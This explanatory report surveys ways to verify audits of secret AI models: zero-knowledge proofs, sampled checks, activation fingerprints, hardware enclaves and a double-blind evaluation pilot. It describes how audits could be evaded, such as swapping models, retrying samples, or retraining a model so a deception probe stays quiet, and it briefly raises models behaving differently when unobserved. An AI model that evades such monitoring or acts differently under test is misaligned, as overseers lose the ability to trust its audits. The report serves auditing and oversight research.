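Wang's lookup tables introduce small errors, averaging 0.026% for GELU, a function that many models apply between multiplications, and 0.003% for the inverse square root that a model uses to rescale its activations. Softmax outputs are off by 0.0000072 on average. These errors hardly affect the model's predictions. In each of the six combinations of models and datasets Wang tested, perplexity, a standard score based on the average loss, changed by less than 0.01%. When Wang replaced the tables with simple polynomial curves, perplexity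 more than doubled, although other systems have used better-tuned curves with much less damage.

For a probe, errors in the activations matter more than errors in the predictions. When tables replaced the exact functions, the largest error in GPT-2's final activations was typically below 0.004. The toy probe from the start multiplied three activations by 1, 1 and 2, so errors of that size could move its score by at most 0.016. Real probes read many more activations, whose errors could add up or cancel out.

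These figures cover only the tables. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) compared a complete whole-number version of a model with the original and found larger differences. The two agreed on the most likely next word at about 85% of 334,705 positions. An earlier version had produced nonsense because it stored the activations passed between layers with too few digits, yet every proof about that version could still have been valid.

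Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, considers the whole-number copy a basic flaw of earlier systems, because it isn't the model customers use. On long texts, the rounding differences can grow until the copy and the real model choose different words. An honest company then can't prove the answer it gave, and the failure reveals a little about the hidden activations. Song's system commits to the model in the number formats the company really uses. It checks a random sample of the steps, comparing each one with a reference calculation that starts from that step's recorded input, so rounding errors can't build up from one step to the next.

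### Has anyone proved a probe's result?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published system that proves a probe score or an activation statistic for a hidden language model. This is a little surprising, since almost every design uses activations. In Liang and colleagues' design, the company commits to the activations at every layer and proves that they are correct. In Wang's design and in Lim and Yong's, the company commits to them at every boundary. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme that needs less computation, in which the company commits to all activations and the auditor checks random paths through the network. But all of these systems treat activations only as intermediate steps toward an output, so the auditor gets good evidence that the hidden activations are correct but no information about what they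 contain.

Designers usually treat hiding a model's internal values as a goal. Song lists activations among the things a proof must not reveal, along with the weights and even the number of layers. *VeriLoRA* (2025), which covers proofs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), also keeps the internal values private. But secrecy doesn't fully explain why nobody has proved a probe's result, because these systems already release one agreed number, such as the loss, while hiding everything used to compute it. A more likely reason is that many of them are meant for customers who want to know whether a provider ran the advertised model, and who care about its answer rather than what happened inside it.

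Three results come closer to a model's internals. South and colleagues proved part of the computation of a small image generator, starting from points in its internal space of possible images. The auditor could see those points, so the proof was about the resulting images rather than hidden activations. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' copyright audit compares features extracted from each training image with features of a copyright holder's image. Such features are often a network's activations, so this may be the closest result to a proved activation statistic, though it concerns images rather than a language model. In *ServeGuard*, Dahlem and Vieira (2026) prove in zero knowledge that a partly secret add-on to a public language model reads its input only through directions that a declared safety monitor covers. Their proof covers the add-on's weights and does not include a score from the monitor.

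There is no known theoretical barrier. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say their approach could in principle handle any function a computer can calculate, and Liang and colleagues list more flexible audits as future work.

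## What do the proofs cost, and what do cheaper versions give up?

Making a proof takes far longer than running the model, while checking one usually takes seconds, so the company does most of the work. The computation needed has dropped quickly, and the results for the largest models date from November 2026. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) used one graphics processor to prove the output of a model with 32 billion weights. Anthropic published FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports using a laptop to make a proof for a toy language model.

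The table compares these with the systems from the previous section and two older ones, zkGPT and zkLLM. The figures for FlashProve come from Solberg, and most of those for the older systems from a survey, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. (One MiB is about 1.05 megabytes.)

| System | Model and text | Proving | Checking | Proof size | Hardware | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
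| *Jolt Atlas* | 0.25 million weights | 14 s | 0.5 s | – | Laptop | Measured |
| Wang | One layer of width 128 | 94 s | about 2 s | 5.7 KB | One CPU | Measured |
| Wang | GPT-2 Small, 124 million | about 14 min | about 6 min | about 83 KB | GPU for proving | Projected |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 22 s | – | 101 KB | CPU server | Measured |
| Liang and colleagues | 1.1–1.5 billion, 512 tokens | 41–59 s | 0.4 s | 17–20 MiB | One A100 GPU | Sum of measured operations |
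| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion, 512 tokens | 131 s | under 0.5 s | – | One A100 GPU | Partly interpolated |
| zkLLM | 13 billion, 2,048 tokens | 803 s | – | under 200 KB | One A100 GPU | Measured |
| Solberg | 32 billion, 4,096 tokens | 93 s | 19 s | 135 MiB | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | Measured, but not zero-knowledge |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s for all 24 | – | 19 MB per text | One H100 GPU | Measured |

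Xia and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, because the systems differ in security level, rounding and text length as well as hardware.

Some of the figures are also less reliable than they look. The totals from Liang and colleagues cover only the main operations. For the 13-billion-weight model, they measured the large multiplications directly but estimated the figures for functions such as softmax from tests at other sizes. They also had the processor to themselves, and the same work took up to 70 times as long when other people were using it.

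Wang extrapolated the figure of 14 minutes for GPT-2 Small from much narrower layers. When Wang tried a complete layer of width 256, a third of GPT-2 Small's, the computer ran out of memory. The estimate assumes that a graphics processor would make the main cryptographic operation 15 to 30 times faster, which gives 68 seconds for each of the model's 12 layers.

### The bill for one audit

Suppose an auditor chooses 500 test conversations of 512 tokens each, and the company proves them one at a time on a 13-billion-weight model:

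500 × 131 s = 65,500 s ≈ 18 hours

The proofs for the 1,000 conversations in the deception-probe example would take 36 hours, plus a one-off half hour to commit to the weights. The proofs are independent, so ten processors would finish them in under four hours.

Covering several texts in one proof saves more time, because the texts share the work on the weights. In Solberg's tests, one proof covering four texts took 2.7 times as long as a proof for a single text. At FlashProve's speed, proving 500 texts of 1,024 tokens each would take 21 batches and about 80 minutes, for a model 30 times larger than the one in the calculation above.

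Proofs for an audit cost little by industry standards, because an audit needs them only for its own test set. Solberg prices a proof for a 4,096-token text at 6.4 cents, based on the rental price of the processor, so 1,000 of them would cost $64. Proving every reply to every customer would cost much more, since each of Solberg's proofs takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers.

However, Solberg's proofs are unsuitable for a secret model because they aren't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them. With one proof per conversation, 19 audits of 1,000 conversations would reach that number. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are smaller.

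### Thirteen billion weights and the frontier

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the limit for such proofs at about 13 billion weights. They compared this with some large models whose sizes are public: Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights (31 times as many), DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, and Kimi K2 has about a trillion (77 times as many). Developers of the leading closed models generally keep their sizes secret.

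These ratios overstate the gap for some models. Kimi K2 is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a small part of the network, and it uses about 32 billion weights per token. Llama 4 Maverick, the model that FlashProve handles, is also a mixture of experts and uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights per token. The company still has to commit to all 400 billion, which took 39 minutes. FlashProve's result is therefore strong evidence that total size is no longer the main obstacle, but weaker evidence about models that use several hundred billion weights per token.

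Long texts are still a problem. A model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Solberg needed 398 seconds for a text of 16,384 tokens, and a test with one twice as long ran out of memory. FlashProve's published results stop at 1,024 tokens, and by default each of its proofs checks only the next word after the text. An auditor studying an AI agent on a long task would need proofs that cover much more.

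### Why proving is slow

AI processors get much of their speed from multiplying 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, and Xia and colleagues point out that multiplying two of those takes several smaller operations, which run on slower parts of the chip. Functions that take almost no computation in ordinary use can also take up most of the proving time. In Liang and colleagues' tests on the smaller models, softmax alone took 56–64% of it.

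The company also has to account for every intermediate number, and these far outnumber the weights. Proving one step of fine-tuning for a 7-billion-weight model with the method in *VeriLoRA* uses about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, which fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the method handles one layer at a time. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving a step takes two to four minutes, around 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

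Newer systems have reduced the slowdown to a factor of less than 100. Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as ordinary software to read the same text. Part of the gain comes from using smaller numbers, which are 31 bits long in Solberg's system. The arithmetic there wraps around at a prime near 2.1 billion, and one ordinary dot product can reach 500 million. If a sum passed the prime, a false calculation could look correct, so Solberg proves a limit on the size of every quantity.

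A company could also shrink the model. Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson (2025), in *TeleSparse*, removed some of the weights of image models and narrowed the range of their activations. This cut proving time and memory by 46% to 67% and accuracy by about 1%. But it helps an auditor only if customers use the smaller model too.

### Proofs of a copy

Deployed models usually run in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each step. This makes the result depend on the order of the steps. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order in which graphics processors add numbers depends on the software and the number of requests they are handling, so the same model can produce slightly different activations for the same text.

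Proofs need exact arithmetic, so most of them cover a whole-number copy of the model instead of the original. Solberg's copy of the 32-billion-weight model agreed with the original on the most likely next word at 86% of positions, close to the 85% Lim and Yong found for theirs. Its perplexity was 8.3% higher than the original's, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary 8-bit copy. For FlashProve, the next word differed at 7–9% of positions. The copies are still about as capable as the originals. On a broad knowledge test, two other models that Solberg converted came within 1.6 points of their original scores. None of these figures measures how much a probe's score would change.

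Solberg proposes that the company serve the whole-number version to its customers, so that the model they use is the same one the proofs cover. This version writes text as fast as an ordinary 8-bit copy when it handles one request at a time. With 32 requests at once, it writes at 79% of the ordinary copy's speed and takes 2.7 times as long to read the prompts. A company would have to accept a slower and slightly less accurate product to be able to prove claims about it.

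Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the floating-point model and write the rounding rules into the proof. Each multiplication and addition then needs about 90 equations. With that many equations, they can't check everything, so they check random samples.

### Checking only part of the work

Sampling is the most common way to make verification cheaper, and it works best against a company that cheats on a large scale. In Wang's system, if a company has altered one layer of a 32-layer model and the auditor checks only 16 at random, the chance of catching it is one half. After five independent audits of this kind, it is

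1 − (1 − 16/32)⁵ ≈ 97%.

As Wang describes it, the company still makes a proof for every layer, so only the auditor saves time. Wang also tried choosing the layers in which small changes affect the output most. The most sensitive half accounted for 62–86% of the models' total sensitivity, compared with 51–79% for a random half. But this method works only if the company can't work out how the layers rank.

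In Song's system, the auditor checks a random sample of individual steps. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, k samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. By default, σ is one half and k is 105 for each of three groups of steps. k is this large because a company could secretly retry until it got a sample that missed the errors. The guarantee still applies only when at least half of the work is wrong. Lowering that threshold to a tenth raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073.

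Half is a reasonable threshold for a customer who suspects that a provider is using a cheaper model, since almost every step would then be wrong. It is much less useful to an auditor checking a single probe result, because a company might need to change only a few steps to get a better result, and those could easily fall below the threshold. Song's method also isn't especially fast yet. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took seven and a half minutes.

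*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, from March 2026, goes much further and cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The company commits to all the activations, and the auditor follows a random path through them from the output back to the input. Suppose the path starts at an activation that the company recorded as 5. Two earlier activations, 2 and 1, feed into it with weights of 1 and 3. Leaving aside the function that a real network applies to the sum, the auditor checks that

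(1 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 5.

The auditor then picks one of the two earlier activations at random, checks it in the same way, and repeats this down to the input. The researchers first considered checking isolated activations, but this worked badly because the differences between two models showed up mostly in the late layers, so a random check in an early layer would probably pass. A path of checks has to go through the late layers, and it ends at an input that the company can't change.

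In tests on an image classifier and a 7-billion-weight language model, the paths exposed every substitute that behaved very differently from the real model. The researchers also tried several ways of forging the activations, and all of them failed. These results are encouraging, but they are only experimental, and a company might find a better way to forge the activations. The method's formal guarantee covers only substitutes whose behaviour differs substantially, so it may not cover a model given a little extra training to keep a probe from triggering, which might behave almost exactly like the original.

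The method also gives up secrecy. The auditor sees the real weights and activations along each path, so every check would leak part of a secret model. The published version doesn't include zero-knowledge proofs, but the paper discusses ways to add them and predicts that the result would still be much faster than a full proof.

### Fingerprints of activations

If someone trustworthy already has the weights, a much simpler check is to run the model again. *TOPLOC* makes this practical with fingerprints of the activations. As the model generates text, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the final layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes, compared with about 262 kilobytes for storing the layer's activations directly in one 8-billion-weight model. The checker runs the model on the same text and compares the activations, allowing for small rounding differences.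 In the developers' tests, this caught every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and raised no false alarms, even across different types of graphics processor.

Re-running the model takes little compute because the checker already has the complete text, which the model can read all at once instead of writing one token at a time. In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate that such a check takes about 1% of the original computation. They object that TOPLOC needs a trusted third party to re-run the model. Their own system spreads the job over many computers and assumes that most of the owners are honest.

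Neither arrangement suits a model whose weights must stay secret, because every checker needs a copy of them. An auditor with a copy could run the probe directly and wouldn't need a fingerprint.

### A projection for training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to verify the training of a frontier model at an extra cost of 2–10% to the developer. That figure is a projection, since nobody has built the system. They cite an earlier estimate that the overhead of such proofs was about 500,000 times the cost of training.

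The saving comes from proving very little. During training, the company would publish hashes of selected intermediate results at every step, while devices on the network recorded hashes of the traffic between machines. An auditor would later pick a step, and the company would run it again and prove that randomly chosen numbers matched the hashes. With 4,605 samples, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the numbers is

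0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰.

Most of the projected cost comes from making the training exactly repeatable, because otherwise the company couldn't reproduce its own hashes. The researchers estimated this part at 1.6–8.2% from tests on a 7-billion-weight model with eight graphics processors, and applied the same range to a model with 405 billion weights. For a $100 million training run, the total projected cost would be $2–10 million. That figure assumes one way of dividing the model among processors. Another common way would cost more until someone writes new software for it.

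They list 13 open problems and estimate that a working proof of concept would take about 36 months. The plan doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning, which they acknowledge are increasingly important for the most capable models. The problem they consider riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that tells a training step how to change each weight, for a model with at least a million weights. They say nobody has done this, presumably meaning in floating point, because Liang and colleagues list two systems that proved whole-number training steps for image models with 3.5 million and 10 million weights. Each step took five to fifteen minutes to prove.

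## How can secure hardware vouch for a test of a hidden model?

With secure hardware, the company runs the model in the ordinary way inside an enclave, and the chip signs a statement about which software produced the result. This is faster than a zero-knowledge proof, where the company has to prove that the calculation was done correctly because the auditor trusts nothing about its computer. The company doesn't need to make a whole-number copy of the model or prove each multiplication, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

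### A key inside the chip

Intel and AMD burn secret numbers into each processor they make that supports enclaves. As Trask and colleagues explain, the chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the public keys. An auditor can therefore confirm remotely that a signed message came from a genuine chip.

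A different key keeps the data secret. The chip creates this key when an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software in the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk, so a cloud company that inspected its own memory chips or hard disks would find only encrypted data.

All this fails if the secret numbers leak, if the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, or if the manufacturer and the cloud company work together to defeat it. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that users still need some trust, but argue that most can accept this because the two firms have little reason to collude against them.

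### Measuring the software

A genuine chip will also run malicious software. If the operating system inside the enclave accepted remote logins, an administrator could change the test program after the auditor had approved it. If the test program could open a network connection, it could copy the auditor's questions to another computer. Neither attack would require breaking the encryption. The enclave therefore has to run restricted software, without remote logins or unnecessary outgoing messages, and the auditor needs evidence that the enclave is running that software.

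The evidence comes from measurements, which are hashes of the software. As the enclave starts, each layer hashes the next one before handing over control. With three layers, the hashes could form this chain:

m₁ = H(firmware)

m₂ = H(m₁ ‖ H(operating system))

m₃ = H(m₂ ‖ H(test program))

Changing the operating system would change m₂ and therefore m₃, so an auditor who knows the right value of m₃ can detect a change in any of the three layers.

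These measurements cover only what the enclave loads when it starts. A model's weights usually arrive later, because the files are very large and the company won't send them until it has checked the enclave. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes one way to measure files that arrive later. Linux can hash files as programs open them and add each hash to a register that software can extend but not rewrite. Alternatively, the test program can hash the weights itself and have the chip sign the hash. Without a step like these, the auditor can identify the software that loaded the model but can't tell which model it was.

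### What the auditor checks

The chip puts the measurements into a report and signs it. Before sending any test questions, the auditor picks a random number, called a nonce, and asks for a report that contains it. The company can't reuse a report it saved before changing the software, because that report wouldn't contain the nonce.

The auditor then checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate, that the report contains 48,213, and that every measurement matches its expected value. The list of expected values has to be current. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) makes this point about a proposed system for auditing hidden AI reviewers, where the evidence is only as reliable as the list and the manufacturer's signing service.

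The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The auditor uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave. Without this connection, the company could show the auditor a genuine report from one machine and receive the questions on another.

Outsiders can't fully check the lowest layers, such as the processor's built-in firmware, because Intel and AMD don't publish the source code for them. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because the auditor already relies on the same manufacturer for the signature. Everyone who uses a given type of chip gets the same firmware, so a cloud company can't supply a special version to deceive one auditor. The chip's report also shows the firmware's security version, so the auditor can refuse a chip that needs an update.

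### Which program does a measurement stand for?

Suppose the report gives the test program's measurement as c45 (a real one would be much longer). The auditor can tell whether the program is the same as yesterday's, but not what it does. To find that out, someone has to read the source code, compile it and check that the result has the measurement c45.

This works only if compiling the same source code always produces exactly the same file, which programmers call a reproducible build. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible, and the reasons can be trivial. For example, a compiler may insert the date or the name of its working folder, which changes the hash completely. If the build is reproducible, anyone, not just the auditor, can rebuild the program and publish the measurement, and one honest person who gets a different value can expose a substitution.

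Few developers let outsiders rebuild their enclave software and check its measurement. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 deployments and found that 91% were not reproducible. For 88 of them, the developers had not published both the source code and something to compare it with (a measurement or the finished program). The researchers tried to rebuild the other 27 and got the right measurement for ten, though three of those required unpublished information from the developers.

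They also interviewed 12 developers, ten of whom said that reproducibility was not a priority or that they had not considered it. Most of the deployments came from a public list of open-source projects, whose developers have less to keep secret than an AI company does. Many of the obstacles to reproducible builds have known solutions, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a signed measurement comes with any way to interpret it.

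One alternative is to compile the program inside another enclave, whose chip signs a statement that this source code produced this program. The auditor doesn't need to repeat the build, but has to trust the hardware for one more step and know that the build tool in that enclave works as claimed. *Kettle* (2026) addresses the second problem by making its build tool reproducible.

Compiling in an enclave can also help when the source code is secret. Imamura's proposal uses two extra enclaves. Suppose the company's source code has the hash 7a1. One enclave compiles the code and signs a statement that 7a1 became the program c45. The other runs automated checks on the code, such as a security scanner or an AI reviewer, and signs a statement that 7a1 passed. If the chip running the test then reports c45, the auditor can conclude that the running program came from code that passed the checks, without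 seeing the program or its source code.

The value of a hardware-backed test depends on the checks it runs. Imamura's small prototype ran a scanner that looks for common security problems in Python code, and a clean scan is weak evidence that a program has no hidden function. Imamura points out that a developer could run many checks and show the auditor only the favourable results. The auditor should therefore choose the checks.

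### From a signed program to a signed result

So far the signature covers only the software. But the chip can also sign a small amount of extra data that the program supplies, and this is how a result gets into the report. For the deception probe, the extra data could be a hash of four items:

H( H(model) ‖ H(probe and threshold) ‖ H(conversations) ‖ 1% )

If the company later named a different model, threshold or percentage, the hash would no longer match. The chip signs whatever the program gives it, without checking that 1% is correct. The auditor believes the figure because the measured program calculates it correctly.

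Imamura describes this kind of attestation as a hardware-backed version of a zero-knowledge proof. However, a company would have to break the underlying cryptography to forge a zero-knowledge proof, while anyone who obtained a chip's private key could sign a false result without doing any calculation.

*Laminator* (2024) describes an early system of this kind for machine learning. A program in the enclave measures a property of a model, and the chip signs the result. The property can be the model's accuracy on a test set, the data and settings used to train it, or its output for a particular input. A buyer or regulator can collect these signed results into a certified fact sheet about the model.

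### Three steps from audit to customer

*Attestable Audits*, a June 2025 paper from the University of Cambridge, extends the idea to language models and the people who use them. It assumes that the company and the auditor don't trust each other and that the cloud company may be hostile. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test. The protocol then has three steps, each run in a new enclave with its own signed statement.

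| Step | What goes into the enclave | What the signed statement ties together |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare (optional) | The original model | Hashes of the original and of its quantised copy |
| Audit | The model or its copy, the audit code and the test data | Hashes of all of these, and the result |
| Use | The audited model and a customer's prompt | The model, its audit result, the prompt and the reply |

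In the preparation step, the company encrypts its model and sends it to an enclave, which makes a quantised copy. Hashes of the original and the copy couldn't show by themselves that the two are related, but the auditor knows that a public program made the copy from the original. This doesn't guarantee that the two behave similarly. The paper treats an audit of the copy as a valid approximation of an audit of the original, but its own results suggest some caution.

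For the audit, the company uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test, both encrypted. The audit code runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area within the enclave, so that neither the model's code nor the auditor's can interfere with the software that reports the result. The enclave releases only one combined result, which it publishes with the signed hashes in a public log.

The last step guards against a company passing an audit with one model and serving another. The enclave that serves customers downloads the audit statement from the log and compares the model hash in it with the hash of the model the company has loaded. If the hashes differ, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise, each reply comes with a signed statement that the audited model wrote it in response to the customer's prompt. A customer who received a harmful reply could show that signed statement to a regulator as evidence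 that the audit had missed something.

This addresses model substitution more directly than comparing a service's replies with a reference, but it requires the company to run its whole service in enclaves. The paper acknowledges that it also doesn't stop customers from trying to copy the model by asking it many questions.

### A slow prototype

The Cambridge researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time ran only on ordinary processors (CPUs), not graphics processors. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, stored at 4-bit precision to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests: a broad knowledge test, a summarising task and a set of conversations that included attempts to get toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on CPUs without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a graphics processor.

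| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Correct on the knowledge test | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores, 4-bit | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores, 4-bit | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores, 4-bit | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, graphics processor, 16-bit | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, generating 1,000 replies of 500 tokens each would take about 75 hours and cost $29 in the enclave, compared with about 41 minutes and 60 cents on the graphics processor.

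Nearly all of this delay came from using a CPU. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower than an ordinary machine. The enclave also doubled the price, because the researchers had to rent a machine with twice as many cores and leave half of them to the host system.

Using the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using a graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 21.7, but that matches the price of the ordinary four-core machine ($2.61, against $0.12 for the graphics processor). The researchers expected that graphics processors with enclave support could bring the overhead down to a factor of about five, but they did not build such a version.

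The same 4-bit model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on the knowledge test in the three CPU set-ups, a spread the researchers attribute mostly to the random choice of words. A signed score is therefore evidence of what happened in one run, and another run could differ by a few points even if nobody cheated. The scores of the 4-bit and 16-bit versions differed by more, although the researchers also gave the two versions different limits on text length. A customer of the 16-bit model would learn only roughly how it performs from an audit of the 4-bit copy.

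To reduce dependence on one manufacturer, the researchers suggest repeating the audit on several companies' enclaves, so that people can choose which signature to trust. This makes it harder to pass off a false result, but it also raises the risk that the model or the test will leak, because every enclave would hold both.

### Rehearsing with GPT-2

An auditor and a company also have to agree on what to run, and the 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute tested how they could do this. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial ran GPT-2 on only five rows of public biology questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100, the first graphics processor to support confidential computing.

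Each side first published a mock version of its file, with the right format but invented contents. A researcher could use the mock files to write test code without seeing the real ones. Both sides then read the code, checked the enclave and approved the run.

The process took 28 minutes for a tiny test of a public model with a public design, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, writing, reading and approving code. The participants said they would have liked something as simple as a web browser's padlock icon, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

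### The double-blind pilot

Isaac, Messing and Lum of Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets on 27 August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Their main concern was that test questions could leak into a model's training data. Six organisations, or parts of them, were involved in the test, which Trask and colleagues describe in detail in a technical report.

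| Organisation | Role in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the code that runs it |
| Google Cloud | Provided the machine and the service that checks its signed reports |
| MLCommons, an industry consortium | Supplied unpublished prompts for the first test |
| AVERI, a nonprofit that studies AI auditing | Carried out the first test and judged the replies |
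| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Tested the model with its own private prompts |
| OpenMined | Supplied PySyft, the software for submitting, approving and running the code |

MLCommons supplied prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of its AILuminate safety benchmark. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's prompts were designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. The model ran on a single machine with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU.

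### How both sides approved the code

Each side in such a test may want to hide code as well as data. The company's inference code, which runs the model, can reveal how the model works, and the evaluator's code can reveal how it scores the answers. But neither side can safely approve code it hasn't read. Trask and colleagues' procedure tries to resolve this in seven steps:

1. The company gathers its weights and inference code, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code.
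2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that side the power to switch the enclave off, but no other special powers.
3. Both sides ask the enclave for a signed report and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test. Otherwise they agree on a standard interface.
5. Both sides upload their files and code, and may black out the secret parts of the code.
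6. Each side reads what it can see of the other's code and decides whether to approve it.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever side they have chosen, or to both.

Step 6 depends on restricting what the blacked-out code can do. Even a secret model consists of simple operations, such as adding and multiplying grids of numbers, that appear in public software libraries. The two sides agree on a list of operations that can't send data anywhere, and a tool checks that the hidden code uses only those. The evaluator doesn't learn how the company has arranged the operations, but knows that none of them can copy the prompts out of the enclave.

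This protects the prompts well but is much weaker evidence about the results, because a company could change a model's answers using only addition and multiplication. To know that the replies came from one particular model, an evaluator would also need a commitment to its weights and a way to check that the hidden code uses them as claimed.

### What left the enclave

In Trask and colleagues' general design, the enclave calculates scores and sends only summary figures to the evaluator. In the pilot, the model's replies came out encrypted. AVERI decrypted them, and its staff judged whether each one broke the safety rules. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or replies, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

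Sending the replies to AVERI allowed people to judge them, which is often better than automatic scoring. It also meant that the chip's signature could not cover the final result, so anyone else relying on a score from the pilot would have to trust AVERI's judgement of the replies as well as the hardware. In *Attestable Audits*, by contrast, the audit code calculates the result inside the enclave.

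Neither the announcement nor the technical report gives the model's results, or even the number of prompts. The pilot is therefore evidence that organisations with real secrets will agree to such a test, but not evidence of how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is.

The pilot also tested only the model's outputs, not its activations, so it was much more like an ordinary black-box test with secret questions than a check on a claim about the model's internals.

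Trask and colleagues also report no timings from the pilot. Their figure for computing overhead, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 post by Nvidia.

### Where the pilot fell short of the design

Trask and colleagues list several ways in which their test departed from their procedure. The most important is that the evaluators could not inspect all of the inference code, and the tool could not check all of it against the list of permitted operations. Google would have had to replace some of its proprietary software to run Gemini using only operations from public libraries, and the team decided that this was too much work for the project. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it.

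AVERI therefore had to trust some of Google's code to keep its prompts secret, and the unread code also limits what anyone can conclude about the model. There is no sign that Google did anything wrong, but the report doesn't mention a published hash of Gemini's weights. Without one, outsiders have no fixed value for checking that the tested model is the one Google sells as Gemini.

Outsiders could not reproduce Google's builds either. Google publishes the source code and expected measurements of the operating system it uses in these enclaves, and outside parties have validated its build process. But each build also uses one of Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical file. Wilde and colleagues found secret material in some of the builds they studied, which also prevents others from reproducing them exactly.

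In the design, each side checks the signed report for itself, but the pilot relied on Google's services to sign and verify it. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators were relying on the company under test in several places. An enclave normally protects its users against the cloud company. A test on another company's cloud, with an independent checking service, would have been stronger evidence that this protection works.

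These weaknesses matter less for the pilot's main purpose than for an auditor who suspects the company of cheating. If Google wanted to keep the test questions out of its training data, even an imperfect enclave would help prevent accidents, such as a server recording every prompt. Everyone who wrote the report works for an organisation that took part, so it isn't an independent assessment of the method.

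Model size will be another obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is small by current standards and ran on one graphics processor. Trask and colleagues expect tests of larger models to need groups of enclaves that exchange encrypted data, which they have not yet tried.

They say computing is no longer the main bottleneck, and that most of the effort now goes into legal agreements and code review. They hope standard procedures will eventually reduce this work to almost nothing, and they too compare the goal to the browser's padlock. A browser can check a website's certificate automatically because the rules are the same for every site. In the pilot, participants had to decide for themselves which code they could leave unread.

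## Can a model's activations be studied inside secure hardware, and at what cost?

To check a claim about activations, such as the deception-probe figure, the auditor needs software inside the enclave that reads the activations as the model runs, which the double-blind pilot did not provide. In 2026 researchers got this to work on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, and using the enclave made the job take about a third longer. But anyone can download GLM-5.1, and no company appears to have allowed such a study of a model whose weights it keeps secret.

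### An interface instead of the weights

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, designed the system behind the trial and described it in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The system combines an enclave, an agreed interface, and egress control, which limits what information may leave the enclave. The auditor's code sends requests to the interface and gets back signals from inside the model, but never the weights. The system is meant for claims that ordinary testing can't settle, such as that a model isn't hiding an ability or that its developer removed its dangerous knowledge.

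In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) list four kinds of access that the design allows. Both work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave for the trial.

| Kind of access | What the auditor can do | A question it might help with |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | Record activations while the model runs | How often does the deception probe fire? |
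| Steering | Change some activations and watch what the model does | Does the model behave worse if it doesn't recognise a test? |
| Expert routing | See which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handle each token | Do dangerous questions go to particular parts? |
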